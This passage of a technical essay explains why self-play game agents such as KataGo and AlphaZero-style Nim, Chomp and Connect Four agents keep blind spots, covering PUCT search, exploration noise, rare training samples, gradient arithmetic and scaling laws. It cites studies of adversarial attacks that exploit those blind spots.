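| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |

The standard agent never played a game without a mistake. In Chomp, its first move was a mistake in every game. In Connect Four, it made its first mistake within the first two moves on average. It did worse in positions reached by random moves, where it matched the solver 59% of the time in Connect Four and 50% and 40% on the two Chomp boards.

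On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the standard agent chose the solver's move on every turn from a winning position in the games Kong and colleagues list. The first player can win there by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After that, the first player mirrors the opponent's moves. An extra column breaks this symmetry. In the sample games on rectangular boards, both players make mistakes early and play correctly once few squares remain, which fits the idea that self-play learns from the end of the game backwards.

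When a lost position is later won, a copy of the agent has failed to exploit a mistake. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions. If such a game enters the training data, the value network learns that these positions are good. In the other 86%, the result agreed with the solver, so the corrective signal was usually present, unlike in the worked example. The agent still missed the best move more than a fifth of the time.

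Solver labels improved play in all three settings, so the network was capable of better moves than it had learned from its own games. This suggests that the standard training signal was too weak. It doesn't show that wrong results were the main problem, because the share of lost positions that were later won rose in two settings.

The rise on the 9 × 10 board probably occurs because one late mistake affects many positions. The game's result gives the wrong sign to every earlier position whose outcome the mistake reversed, even if both sides had played perfectly until then. With solver labels, 26 of the 60 games contained a mistake. The first one came after about 12 moves on average, when the second player had already faced about six lost positions. If that player went on to win all 26 games, it would have won from about 156 lost positions, close to the 149 that Kong and colleagues counted.

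Strong play from the normal start also didn't guarantee correct play elsewhere. On the 10 × 11 board, the agent with solver labels played all 60 games perfectly but chose a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly reached positions. It probably never encountered many of the other six in its own perfect games.

In these small experiments, each Chomp agent trained on about 7,000 games and each Connect Four agent on about 14,000, compared with millions for KataGo. Some of the errors might disappear with more training, so they do not yet count as blind spots. Kong and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of search or the network design enough to isolate the cause. In Chomp, they tried giving the network the last three boards as input, but agreement with the solver stayed about the same or fell.

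### Nim

Nim shows more clearly how a program can learn to predict its own games without learning who should win. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heap sizes determine the winner under perfect play. If they are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move loses. Otherwise, that player can win by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column.

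Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Training losses fell in all three cases, and the agents' ratings against their own earlier versions rose, although with seven heaps progress largely stopped after about 420 rounds of training. But the value network identified the true winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than random guessing.

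Falling losses and rising ratings don't measure progress towards V∗. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish champions from experts. A champion can get the best possible result from the normal start, while an expert finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion may succeed by keeping the game in positions it understands.

Even with five heaps, the agent had serious gaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The policy network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight. After more than four million visits, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

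But in five-heap Nim, self-play produced much of the necessary information, and the main problem was that the neural network failed to extract it. Zhou and Riis showed this by replacing the network with a table that stores a separate policy and value for each position, while keeping the training method the same. The table's policy was about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network's. The table was about as accurate as the network at judging who was winning.

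Zhou and Riis then changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, and the neural network learned it within ten rounds. They conclude that the main obstacle in ordinary Nim is parity, the need to tell whether a count is odd or even. Changing one counter can reverse the answer, so similar-looking positions are a poor guide.

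Both controls used five heaps, which allow only 3,840 positions, so self-play can revisit them often. The controls therefore do not show how much missing experience matters in larger games. The two problems can also reinforce each other. In earlier work that Zhou and Riis cite, even a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network to guessing on parity. Self-play produces such labels whenever a copy of the agent fails to win from a winning position.

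### KataGo against an exact solver

Some Go endgames can be solved exactly because safe stones divide the board into small, independent areas. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such endgames to compare KataGo with perfect play. They started with 22 problems from a mathematical textbook on Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and can win by half a point.

KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of these problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. The success rate rose at first with more search but then fell, and several problems remained unsolved at the largest search tested. In one of them, only one move wins, yet KataGo rated every move's chance of winning below 40%. In another, it gave high win rates to losing moves as well as winning ones.

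Husna and Müller then had KataGo play against the solver from easier endgames, with 500 visits per move. KataGo kept a winning position in 90.8% of matches from one set and in all matches from another. On individual positions from the first set, it had found a correct move about 98% of the time with just 100 visits. Small error rates add up over a game because a perfect opponent can exploit any mistake that gives away the win.

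Many of the errors occurred in long corridors of empty points, where several moves have similar values. KataGo often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. Such an error rarely decides an ordinary game, because few games are close enough for a point to matter. Wu designed KataGo's search to value a better score as well as a win, so the error still matters somewhat. But in self-play the opponent is a copy of KataGo, which may misjudge the same corridor and lose the point it gained.

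Playing KataGo against itself from the same endgames would show how often this happens. If it kept the win more often against a copy of itself than against the solver, the difference would measure how many of its mistakes go unpunished in self-play. Husna and Müller compared KataGo only with the solver, so their results show that it falls short of perfect play but not how much of that shortfall self-play would reveal.

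## Why does searching ahead not reveal the mistake?

Searching ahead can miss a refutation that rarely appears in the agent's own games, because the search chooses which lines to examine using the same policy and value networks that contain the blind spot. With unlimited visits, the search would examine every line of play and never make a mistake, but a real search can examine only some of them.

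### How the search chooses a move

At each position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence bound for trees":

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value estimate from all visits through move a, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P(a) is the move's prior. N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and n(a) is the number of visits to move a. The constant c sets the balance between exploring and following the best result so far. Wu used 1.1 for KataGo.

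The part after the plus sign is a bonus that grows while the search examines other moves and shrinks each time it examines this one. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess programs, this bonus keeps several reasonable moves under consideration even after one looks best. But the bonus is proportional to the prior, so the search can go a very long time without examining a move with a tiny prior.

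### A correct move with a prior of 0.008%

KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a prior of only 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. Suppose c is 1 and the search values such a move 0.1 lower than its top-rated move, a difference of five percentage points in the chance of winning. Before the move's first visit, n(a) is 0, so the bonus is P√N, which offsets the 0.1 difference when N reaches (0.1/P)².

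| Prior | Visits before the move is first tried |
|---|---|
| 0.008% | 1.6 million |
| 0.03% | 110,000 |
| 0.11% | 8,300 |
| 2.5% | 16 |

KataGo's full training searches used 600 visits at first, then 1,000 and later 1,500, according to a message from Wu that Wang and colleagues quote. Trying the move with a prior of 0.008% would therefore take about 1,000 times as many visits as the largest of these searches. With 1,500 visits and the same deficit, the search tries only moves with a prior above about 0.26%.

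These figures are approximate because they leave out the favourite's bonus. If the favourite has a prior of 75%, a move with a prior of 2.5% is first tried after about 60 visits instead of 16, while the 1.6 million figure barely changes.

The deficit of 0.1 is also an assumption, since the search has no estimate for a move it has never tried. For such a move, KataGo uses the position's average value minus up to 0.2, but it subtracts nothing at the root, the position on the board, when exploration noise is on. With no deficit, the move at 0.008% gets its first visit after roughly 9,000 visits, which is still six times the training budget. Deeper in the tree, with a deficit of 0.2, the first visit takes about 6 million visits.

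One visit is also rarely enough. If the value network scores the resulting position poorly and the deficit stays at 0.1, the tenth visit requires 100 times as many total visits as the first. In an extreme case, the Nim search tried the winning move only about nine times in four million visits.

### Random noise at the root

At the root, AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the priors:

P(a) = 0.75 × P_network(a) + 0.25 × η(a)

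The noise η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which here puts most of its weight on a few randomly chosen moves. KataGo's documentation roughly describes the effect on an empty board as picking about 10.83 of the 361 legal moves and giving each a prior of about 2.5%. A particular move therefore receives substantial noise in about 3% of searches. When it does, the search first tries it after tens of visits.

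KataGo adds this noise only in full searches, which it runs on about a quarter of turns. On the other turns, it runs a fast search without noise and records no policy target.

In informal tests, Wu found that a good move picked by noise could still get a poor first evaluation and no further visits. KataGo therefore forces the search to give such moves at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's prior probability and N is the total number of visits. For a prior of 2.5% and 1,500 total visits, that is about nine. The program then removes the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out well. This keeps the policy network from learning the many bad moves that noise selects, but it also means that the search has only about nine visits to find out that a move with this prior is good.

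Below the root, those visits follow the ordinary priors, because the search adds noise only at the root. In the earlier example, White needs three specific moves to capture Black's group. If each has a prior near 0.008%, noise may lead the search to try one of them, but nine visits will almost certainly miss the other two. Each new position becomes the root of a new search, so White could still play the capture one move at a time. But noise would have to favour the right move on all three turns, which happens about 27 times in a million (0.03³), and White would have to choose each move despite its low value.

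According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), stronger noise makes the agent play worse moves and distorts the policy targets, which slows learning. Stronger noise also has a limited effect on a long search. *BRExIt* (2022) states that value estimates from deeper in the tree eventually outweigh the noise over many hundreds of visits.

Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) found that PUCT often needs an impractical number of visits to return to a good move after misleading early evaluations, so in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* they added exploration below the root. About 1% of visits leave the best-known line at a random depth, with each further level half as likely, and try a move the search has not examined. This added about 100 Elo in crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. They tested only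 networks that had finished training, so the effect on self-play is unknown. Each exploratory visit also tries just one new move, while a refutation may need several in a row.

KataGo's developers changed the noise differently. They noticed that even a badly underrated move usually has a higher prior than most legal moves, many of which are pointless, so KataGo spreads half of the noise evenly and concentrates the other half on moves whose priors stand out. If 40 moves qualified, each would be picked in roughly 15% of searches instead of 3%. The developers never validated this shaped noise in controlled runs, and in the documentation they call the evidence for it "merely suggestive".

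KataGo also flattens the root priors with a temperature T, raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. In the 2020 training run, T started at 1.25 and fell towards 1.1 over the course of each game. This raises a prior of 0.008% to at most about 0.05% early in the game and 0.02% later, which is still too low for the move to get a visit in the example above. The temperature mainly helps maintain the priors of moves whose search values are close to that of the top move.

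### How a low prior sustains itself

The PUCT formula explains how an undervalued move can disappear from the training games.

Suppose a move starts with a prior of 5% and the search keeps undervaluing it by 0.1. With 1,500 visits and c = 1, the move gets about 18 visits, or 1.2% of the total. Once the policy network learns that share, the next search gives the move about 4 visits, and the one after that gives it 1. The prior is then below 0.1%, and without noise the search no longer tries the move. Real training also lowers the prior, but more gradually.

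Later games and policy targets then contain almost no evidence of whether the low value was correct. When the value is correct, the same process is useful because it keeps the search from wasting visits on bad moves.

Priors can also drift without any value error. According to KataGo's documentation, PUCT tends to give the move with the highest prior a larger share of visits than that prior, even if the alternatives are equally good. Root temperature counteracts this drift, but it can't correct a wrong value estimate.

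Search can even make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, which the policy plays with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most likely moves and picks the better one earns 0.

An alternative search method samples the moves to examine at random according to their priors, without repeats, and uses the same random draw to help choose among them. It provably does at least as well as the policy network on average if the search evaluates the moves correctly. Newer training runs of Leela Chess Zero can use this method. It gives moves with low priors a fairer chance of being examined, but the proof does not cover blind spots, because there the search evaluates the right move incorrectly.

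The value network can also mislead the search, and *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero's value errors were largest in positions that were rare or absent in training. In one example, the policy network chose a winning move, but the value network predicted a loss. When this happens, search can lead the agent to reject the winning move.

### Why averaging does not remove the error

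Suppose the search does reach the refutation on a few visits. Of 1,000 visits through a move that leaves Black's group in danger, 990 stop before the capture, at positions the value network estimates at +0.98 for Black. The other 10 reach the capture and return −1. The average is 0.96, so the move still looks winning.

The search can recover from this because it also uses PUCT to choose White's moves. Once the capture scores well for White, the search visits it more often and Black's average falls. But this correction has to propagate up the tree, and at each of White's turns the right move must first overtake alternatives that look better.

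In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) calculate how slow search can be in the worst case. In their problem, a player has 20 chances to stop. Stopping immediately earns a reward of 0.95, and each step of delay reduces the reward for stopping by 0.05, but a player who never stops receives 1. Every step towards the best result therefore looks like a mistake. Even if stopping and continuing have equal priors, each additional step roughly squares the number of visits required. AlphaZero's rule needs more than 10²⁰⁰ visits to find the best line, while checking every possible sequence would take about a million.

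This is a lower bound for a problem designed to be difficult, and it would not apply to a program that never revisits finished lines. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that similar worst-case results for an older form of tree search fail to explain why it works so well in Go. Most Go positions give some indication of the right direction before the end of a line, but in the cyclic trap KataGo often gets almost none until just before the capture.

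KataGo has a method for correcting repeated errors during a search. It groups positions in the tree by their last two moves and the 5-by-5 area around the latest one. If deeper search shows that the value network overestimated part of a group, KataGo lowers its estimates for the rest of that group. This gained 30 to 60 Elo points, but it can't correct the error unless some line in the search reaches the capture.

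KataGo also gives more weight to estimates that the network predicts will be accurate. The network learns to predict its own error by comparing its estimates with the search's values over the next few turns of self-play. In a blind spot, the estimates and the search's values probably agree until shortly before the capture, so the wrong estimates may get more weight than usual.

### What more search achieves

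Wang and colleagues measured how the cyclic adversary performed as they gave KataGo more search. This version of KataGo had no patch against early passing and had not been trained on cyclic positions.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo's own win rate rose from 2.7% at 4,096 visits to 28% at 10 million. That took about 2,400 times as much search, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each covers only 50 games. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel search threads at 10 million visits but only 10 at one million. More threads tend to weaken play for a given number of visits, so the last row may understate the benefit of search.

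Win rates don't directly measure how often KataGo recognised the danger, partly because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. In 50 games at one million visits, the adversary lost nine, but in five of those it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. KataGo had therefore been in a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and a Go expert identified the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo then chose a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. More search clearly helped, though the sample is small.

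They also examined six positions in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. KataGo found the right move in five of them with 500,000 visits. In the sixth, it failed with one million visits and succeeded with 2.5 million. The network's guidance saved surprisingly little work in that position, because there are only 8 million possible three-move sequences if each player has about 200 legal moves per turn.

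The adversary also adapted to deeper search. When KataGo used 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. When a later version of the adversary played against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

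Search corrects some other errors with much less computation, including the one that the pass attack exploits. Tseng and colleagues found a "gift" attack on a later KataGo network, in which the network gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the superko rule. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) added two meaningless stones to Go positions to provoke obvious mistakes. This succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search and more than 58% of the time against agents with 50 visits.

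Searching more during a match also does not improve the training data, which come from searches of at most 1,500 visits. Using 500,000 visits in every full training search would take over 300 times as much computation per search, and even with that many visits, KataGo failed to find a winning move in two of the ten test positions.

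## How much does a rare loss teach?

If a self-play game ends in the capture of a cyclic group, the result is evidence against the value network's estimate, but its effect on the network depends on how often such games occur. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Wu estimated that large cyclic groups arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, not counting groups that are safe for some other reason. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

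This estimate comes from experience, not a count of KataGo's games, but it has some indirect support. KataGo's developers later started a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions that already contained cyclic groups. Within two months, the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. Wu inferred that these positions had previously been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent, and said in the Go Magic interview that they were probably very rare in training rather than completely absent. The calculations below use the same rate as the earlier worked example, one game in 10,000.

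### How much information does a result carry?

A result is informative only if it was uncertain beforehand. If a player loses with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

| Probability of losing | Bits per game | Games per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2 |
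| 0.01 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.000008 | 0.00015 | 6,800 |

At p = 0.001, a loss carries about 10 bits, but each of the other 999 results in a thousand carries almost none. The last row uses the capture rate from the worked example. A self-play game usually yields close to one bit, because two equal copies each win about half their games. Inside a blind spot, however, one result is much more likely than the other, so a game yields much less on average.

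Estimating a small failure rate p also takes many games. In n games, the expected number of losses is np, and chance typically shifts the count by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 losses, or about 100,000 games at p = 0.001. Getting within 10% about 95% of the time takes four times as many games.

Noticing that a forecast is wrong is easier than measuring the exact rate. Suppose that the network predicts a 99% chance of winning from some kind of position, but the agent actually wins 95% of the time. The standard error, the typical chance variation in a win rate measured over n games, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n). For the gap of 0.04 to equal two standard errors,

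n = 0.95 × 0.05 × (2 / 0.04)² ≈ 119

In 119 such games, the forecast implies about one loss, while the agent loses about six. If the position arises once in 10,000 games, it takes about 1.2 million games to see it 119 times.

KataGo's first 56 million games would have given a statistician plenty of data on these positions, but the network doesn't keep a separate count for each kind of position. Training has to identify the loop as the feature that matters among games that differ in many other ways. Even a perfect correction would lower the forecast only to 95%, so the agent would still evaluate a lost position as won. The forecast can fall further only if the copies find the capture more often.

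Counting bits can also make learning look harder than it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on training language models, points out that reinforcement learning can bring large gains in as few as ten training steps, although each attempt may return only a success or a failure. It explains that these few bits all concern the task, and that a model with extensive prior training needs only a small adjustment. The essay accepts that a shortage of bits does limit learning from scratch, as AlphaZero does.

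KataGo late in training is an intermediate case. It began from random play, but by then it could already judge most captures well, so it might have needed only a little more information to handle loops. The rapid change after the developers added cyclic positions fits this idea. In ordinary self-play, though, the few relevant bits arrive mixed with the results of millions of unrelated games.

### Which move was at fault?

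A lost game does not identify the mistake that lost it. Working out which decisions deserve the blame is the credit assignment problem.

In the annotated cyclic attack, the game continued for 109 moves after KataGo's last chance to save its group. If a self-play game went the same way, every position recorded from it would count as a loss for the losing player, including positions from which that player could still have won. The result wouldn't show whether the opening, a fight in another corner or the neglected group caused the loss. The learner would need many more games to separate these causes, which it could do because harmless features also appear in games that the player wins.

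KataGo's ownership forecasts partly address this problem. Wu explains in the KataGo paper that a network that receives only the final result has to "guess" which aspect of the position caused the loss. The ownership forecasts provide more specific feedback. If a cyclic group dies, the forecast may have assigned its points to the wrong player, and the correction applies directly to that area. In comparison runs of about two days, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets.

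Ownership targets show where on the board a forecast failed, but not which move made the capture unavoidable. KataGo developed its blind spot even though it trained on these targets, so better credit assignment alone did not prevent it.

Producing more game results can also improve the value network. KataGo's fast searches let it finish more games with the same computation. Wu found that training without them took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. In an informal test with 600 visits on every turn, the network had too few games to learn from and overfitted badly, fitting accidents of those games instead of general patterns. Wu doubled the replay window for that comparison but suspected that this only partly solved the problem.

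### How long does a corrective sample last?

KataGo trains on a replay window that grows more slowly than its total data. In the run that Wu describes, the number of positions in the window was

250,000 × [1 + 0.4 × ((N / 250,000)^0.75 − 1) / 0.75]

where N is the number of positions recorded so far. By the end of the run, N was about 241 million and the window held about 22 million, or roughly 380,000 games. A position that arises once in 10,000 games would appear in about 38 of them. If the agent lost 5% of those, the window would contain about two corrective losses. The calculation above required 119 instances just to distinguish a 95% win rate from a 99% forecast.

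Over the whole run, training drew about 954 million examples from the 241 million recorded positions, so it used each position about four times on average. After a corrective sample leaves the window, its effect remains in the network's parameters, but later updates can overwrite it.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this kind of forgetting in agents that learn alone. Their agents used a neural network to estimate the value of each action and trained on a store of recent experience. Large penalties for disasters did not prevent the forgetting. Once the disasters had left the store, the updated network no longer gave low values to the actions that led to them, so the agent could repeat the mistake.

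An agent can forget how to avoid a danger even if it keeps all its past experience. While it avoids the danger, it adds no new examples of it, so the old examples become an ever smaller share of the data. *Trial without Error* (2017) measured this effect in Pong. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

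Neither experiment used self-play, and a learner can sometimes keep a skill after losing the old data. Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo victim and its adversary in alternating rounds. During each round, all of the adversary's data from the previous round left its training window, yet later adversaries could still beat earlier victims. The adversaries all used variations of the cyclic attack, so each round probably gave them practice in much the same skill. A self-play agent gets little such practice with a position it almost never reaches.

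### How do common positions outweigh rare ones?

Even while a corrective sample is in the window, it competes with samples on which the faulty rule works. Wu suspects that KataGo learned a simple way to count a group's liberties that is right in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on large loops. A more general method would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, but would barely reduce the average loss.

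*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) analyses a similar trade-off in data with many subgroups, some of them rare. When the training data contain only one example from a subgroup, fitting that example can improve later predictions if the subgroup is merely uncommon, but has no significant benefit if it is extremely rare. By the same reasoning, a self-play agent can do very well at its training task while ignoring cyclic groups.

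Ordinary positions also add noise to the gradient estimate. Training adjusts the network along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters the loss fastest, which it estimates from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider self-driving cars, for which nearly every mile is uneventful. At the safety level of human drivers, a fatal accident happens on average about once every 100 million miles.

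Liu and Feng divide the data into rare, critical events and normal events. In their model, the gradients from normal events average out to zero, but individual ones still vary. If gradients have the same average squared size in both groups, and a fraction ρ of the data is critical, then

variance using all events ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with normal events set to zero

For ρ = 1/10,000, the ordinary estimate therefore needs at least 10,000 times as many examples to be equally precise. The assumption about gradient sizes is most plausible early in training. Later, a Go network predicts many positions almost perfectly, so those positions produce small gradients. But close games still have uncertain results, so some of the noise remains.

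In another respect, the model may understate how hard blind spots are to correct. It assumes that normal events have no effect on average, but ordinary Go positions may reinforce the faulty rule. Setting the normal events to zero would also require knowing which events are critical. This is a difficulty for methods that give rare failures more weight.

### Doesn't a confident mistake produce a large correction?

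If the network predicts a 99% chance of winning, a defeat produces a cross-entropy loss of −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6, while a win produces −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01. The defeat therefore produces about 460 times as much loss as the win, which may seem enough to compensate for its rarity.

The gradient is more directly relevant, because it determines how much training changes the forecast. Measured at the network's raw output, before conversion into a probability, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99 after a defeat, which lowers the forecast, and 0.01 after a win, which raises it. One defeat cancels 99 wins, so if the agent wins 99% of these games, the forecast stays at 99%.

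If the agent wins only 95%, the correction does point the right way. In 100 such games, the downward push exceeds the upward push by

5 × 0.99 − 95 × 0.01 = 4

or 0.04 per game. Since the position arises only once in 10,000 games, the average over all games is 0.000004.

The surprising defeats' share of the total loss is similarly small. They happen once in 200,000 games, so they add 4.6 / 200,000 = 0.000023 to the average loss. For comparison, a forecast of 50% always has a loss of 0.69. If the average loss over all recorded positions were 0.4, the surprising defeats would account for about 0.006% of it.

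Training can't remove all of that loss, because the agent would still lose 5% of these games. Changing the forecast from 99% to 95% reduces the average loss in the affected games by about 0.041, and the average over all games by about 0.000004, or one part in 100,000 of the total. If the same change made ordinary forecasts worse by more than 0.000004 on average, the total loss would rise, and training would tend to undo the change.

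In AlphaZero, a confident mistake can even produce a smaller gradient than an ordinary surprise. Its value output is v = tanh(u), where u is the raw output and the tanh function keeps v between −1 and +1. With the squared-error loss, the size of the gradient with respect to u is

2 × |z − v| × (1 − v²)

If a value network has a tanh output and is trained on squared error, the gradient at the input to the tanh after a loss has size 2(1 + v)(1 − v²), where v is the predicted value. This is 2 if the network had rated the position as even (v = 0), but only about 0.16 if it had predicted a 99% chance of winning (v = 0.98). The error, 1 + v, nearly doubles between these two cases, but 1 − v² falls from 1 to about 0.04. KataGo avoids this problem by using cross-entropy loss, but its soft resignation still reduces the correction because the program records fewer positions when one side appears to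 be lost.

### Do more games make up for rarity?

Playing more games produces more corrective samples, but does not increase their share of the data. The public training run of KataGo, which began in November 2020, had produced about 59.7 million games when its data reached 3 billion positions. By 4.6 billion positions, KataGo had played about 92.8 million. At a rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of games with the position would rise from about 6,000 to 9,300. (The real run also included games that started from cyclic positions.)

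Longer training can still help, because a small push in a consistent direction adds up while random noise partly cancels out. The benefit depends on how often rare positions come up in the agent's games relative to common ones.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured this for AlphaZero agents playing Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. In Pentago, players place marbles and rotate sections of the board to line up five, while in Oware they capture seeds by sowing them around a board. Neumann and Gros ranked every position by how often the agents visited it. The frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to

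1 / n^α

with α between 0.75 and 1.05. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and it also describes the frequencies of words in natural language. At α = 1, the thousandth most common position appears a thousandth as often as the most common one.

The pattern comes mainly from how the game tree branches. All games pass through the same starting position and then spread over exponentially many continuations, so even random play produces a similar distribution. Making the agents' moves less random concentrated the games further. In Connect Four, at the least random settings, a small set of repeatedly played positions accounted for 75% to 90% of all visits.

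Neumann and Gros then measured the value network's errors. In Connect Four, the agents learned positions in descending order of frequency, so the average error rose steadily with frequency rank, even when an exact solver supplied the correct values. This is surprising because rare positions tend to come later in the game and are easier. The solver's computing time fell exponentially with rank.

The analysis left out positions that appeared only once, although they were most of those encountered in training. A network can still evaluate such a position correctly if it resembles others. In Go, full-board positions seldom repeat after the opening, so how often a pattern such as a loop appears probably matters more than how often any exact position does.

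### When larger networks played worse

A larger network can store more, so it might have room for rare cases as well as common ones. In Connect Four, larger networks predicted the solver's values more accurately. In Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell.

In checkers and Oware, captures gradually empty the board, and many different games end in the same few positions. Checkers, for example, has only 992 possible arrangements of two kings. The most common positions therefore include endgames as well as openings. In Oware, the 100 or so most common positions were openings, but soon after that in the ranking, more than 80% of positions came from late in the game.

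At this transition, errors jumped for all but the largest Oware networks, in some cases by a factor of ten. The largest networks predicted endgames better but openings worse. This is a bad tradeoff, because even an unguided search can solve many of these endgames, while openings require good judgement. During training, the largest network's errors on openings fell and then rose, while its errors on endgames kept falling.

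Neumann and Gros suggest that the results of games from opening positions change as the agent improves, while the results of endgames stay nearly fixed. The network would then have to keep relearning openings, and these shifting targets may reduce its ability to learn. This is a hypothesis, and simply removing late positions from training did not solve the problem.

Neumann and Gros note that Go games do not converge on a few endings in this way, so making KataGo's network larger need not make it weaker. But the Oware result shows that extra capacity does not automatically go to the positions that matter most for winning.

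### How slowly does the unlearned remainder shrink?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a simple way to calculate how much more data helps. They treat a network's knowledge as a list of separate skills, ranked by how often the data require them. Suppose that the skill at rank k is needed with probability

pₖ = A / k^(1 + a)

where a is positive and A makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the network learns a skill once it has seen τ examples of it.

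After D examples, the network has seen skill k about D × pₖ times. The last skill it has learned, at rank n, is therefore the one for which D × pₙ = τ, which gives

n = (A × D / τ)^(1/(1 + a))

The unlearned remainder is the share of cases that need a skill beyond rank n. Adding up their probabilities gives approximately

remainder ≈ (A / a) × n^(−a)

Since n grows as D^(1/(1 + a)), the remainder shrinks as D^(−a/(1 + a)). Halving it takes 2^((1 + a)/a) times as much data.

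| Exponent of the frequencies, 1 + a | Data needed to halve the remainder |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much |
| 1.4 | 11 times as much |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times as much |

The exponents that Neumann and Gros measured are mostly at or below 1, where this formula no longer applies because the probabilities of an endless list would not have a finite sum. For an exponent of exactly 1 and a finite list of K skills, pₖ is about 1/(k ln K), and

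remainder ≈ 1 − ln n / ln K

Here n is proportional to D, so each tenfold increase in data reduces the remainder by the same amount, ln 10 / ln K. With a trillion skills, that is one twelfth of all cases, so reducing the remainder from a half to a quarter would take a thousand times as much data.

The network needs about τ/p examples in total to learn a single skill, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data. The overall remainder shrinks more slowly because many rarer skills are still unlearned. A limited replay window increases the data needed for even a single skill if the network must see all τ examples within one window. KataGo's window grows roughly as N^0.75, where N is the total amount of data generated, so the data required would grow as (1/p)^(4/3), and a skill ten times rarer would take about 22 times as much.

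Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial task made up of 500 smaller ones. Each small task was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even, and the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each task stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. A few corrective samples might therefore have no visible effect on a blind spot, even if many more would remove it.

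Real skills are less clearly separated. Neumann and Gros found that AlphaZero's errors rose smoothly with rank instead of jumping at a threshold, probably because knowledge from one position applies to others. Handling cyclic groups may also take more than one skill. Wu noted that these groups involve many distinct tactical cases and that some seemed harder for KataGo to learn than others. If the network has to learn these cases separately, each is rarer than the 0.1% estimated for the whole class.

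## Why does skill in ordinary positions not carry over?

A network doesn't need practice with every kind of position if what it learned elsewhere still applies. Most Go positions after the opening are new to KataGo, and it usually judges them well. It probably misjudges large loops because it relies on a rule that works for almost every group in its training games but not for these loops.

This is a failure under distribution shift. Suppose the rule misjudges every endangered loop and nothing else. It then fails in the fraction q of games that contain such a loop. In self-play, at the rate used earlier of one game in 10,000, q is 0.01%. The cyclic adversary raises q without changing the rule. Even in the ten lost games that Wang and colleagues examined, the adversary had always built a loop or a loop with one stone missing. Against this opponent q is close to 1, so an error that barely affected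 KataGo's average performance now decides most games.

### Counting liberties by passing messages

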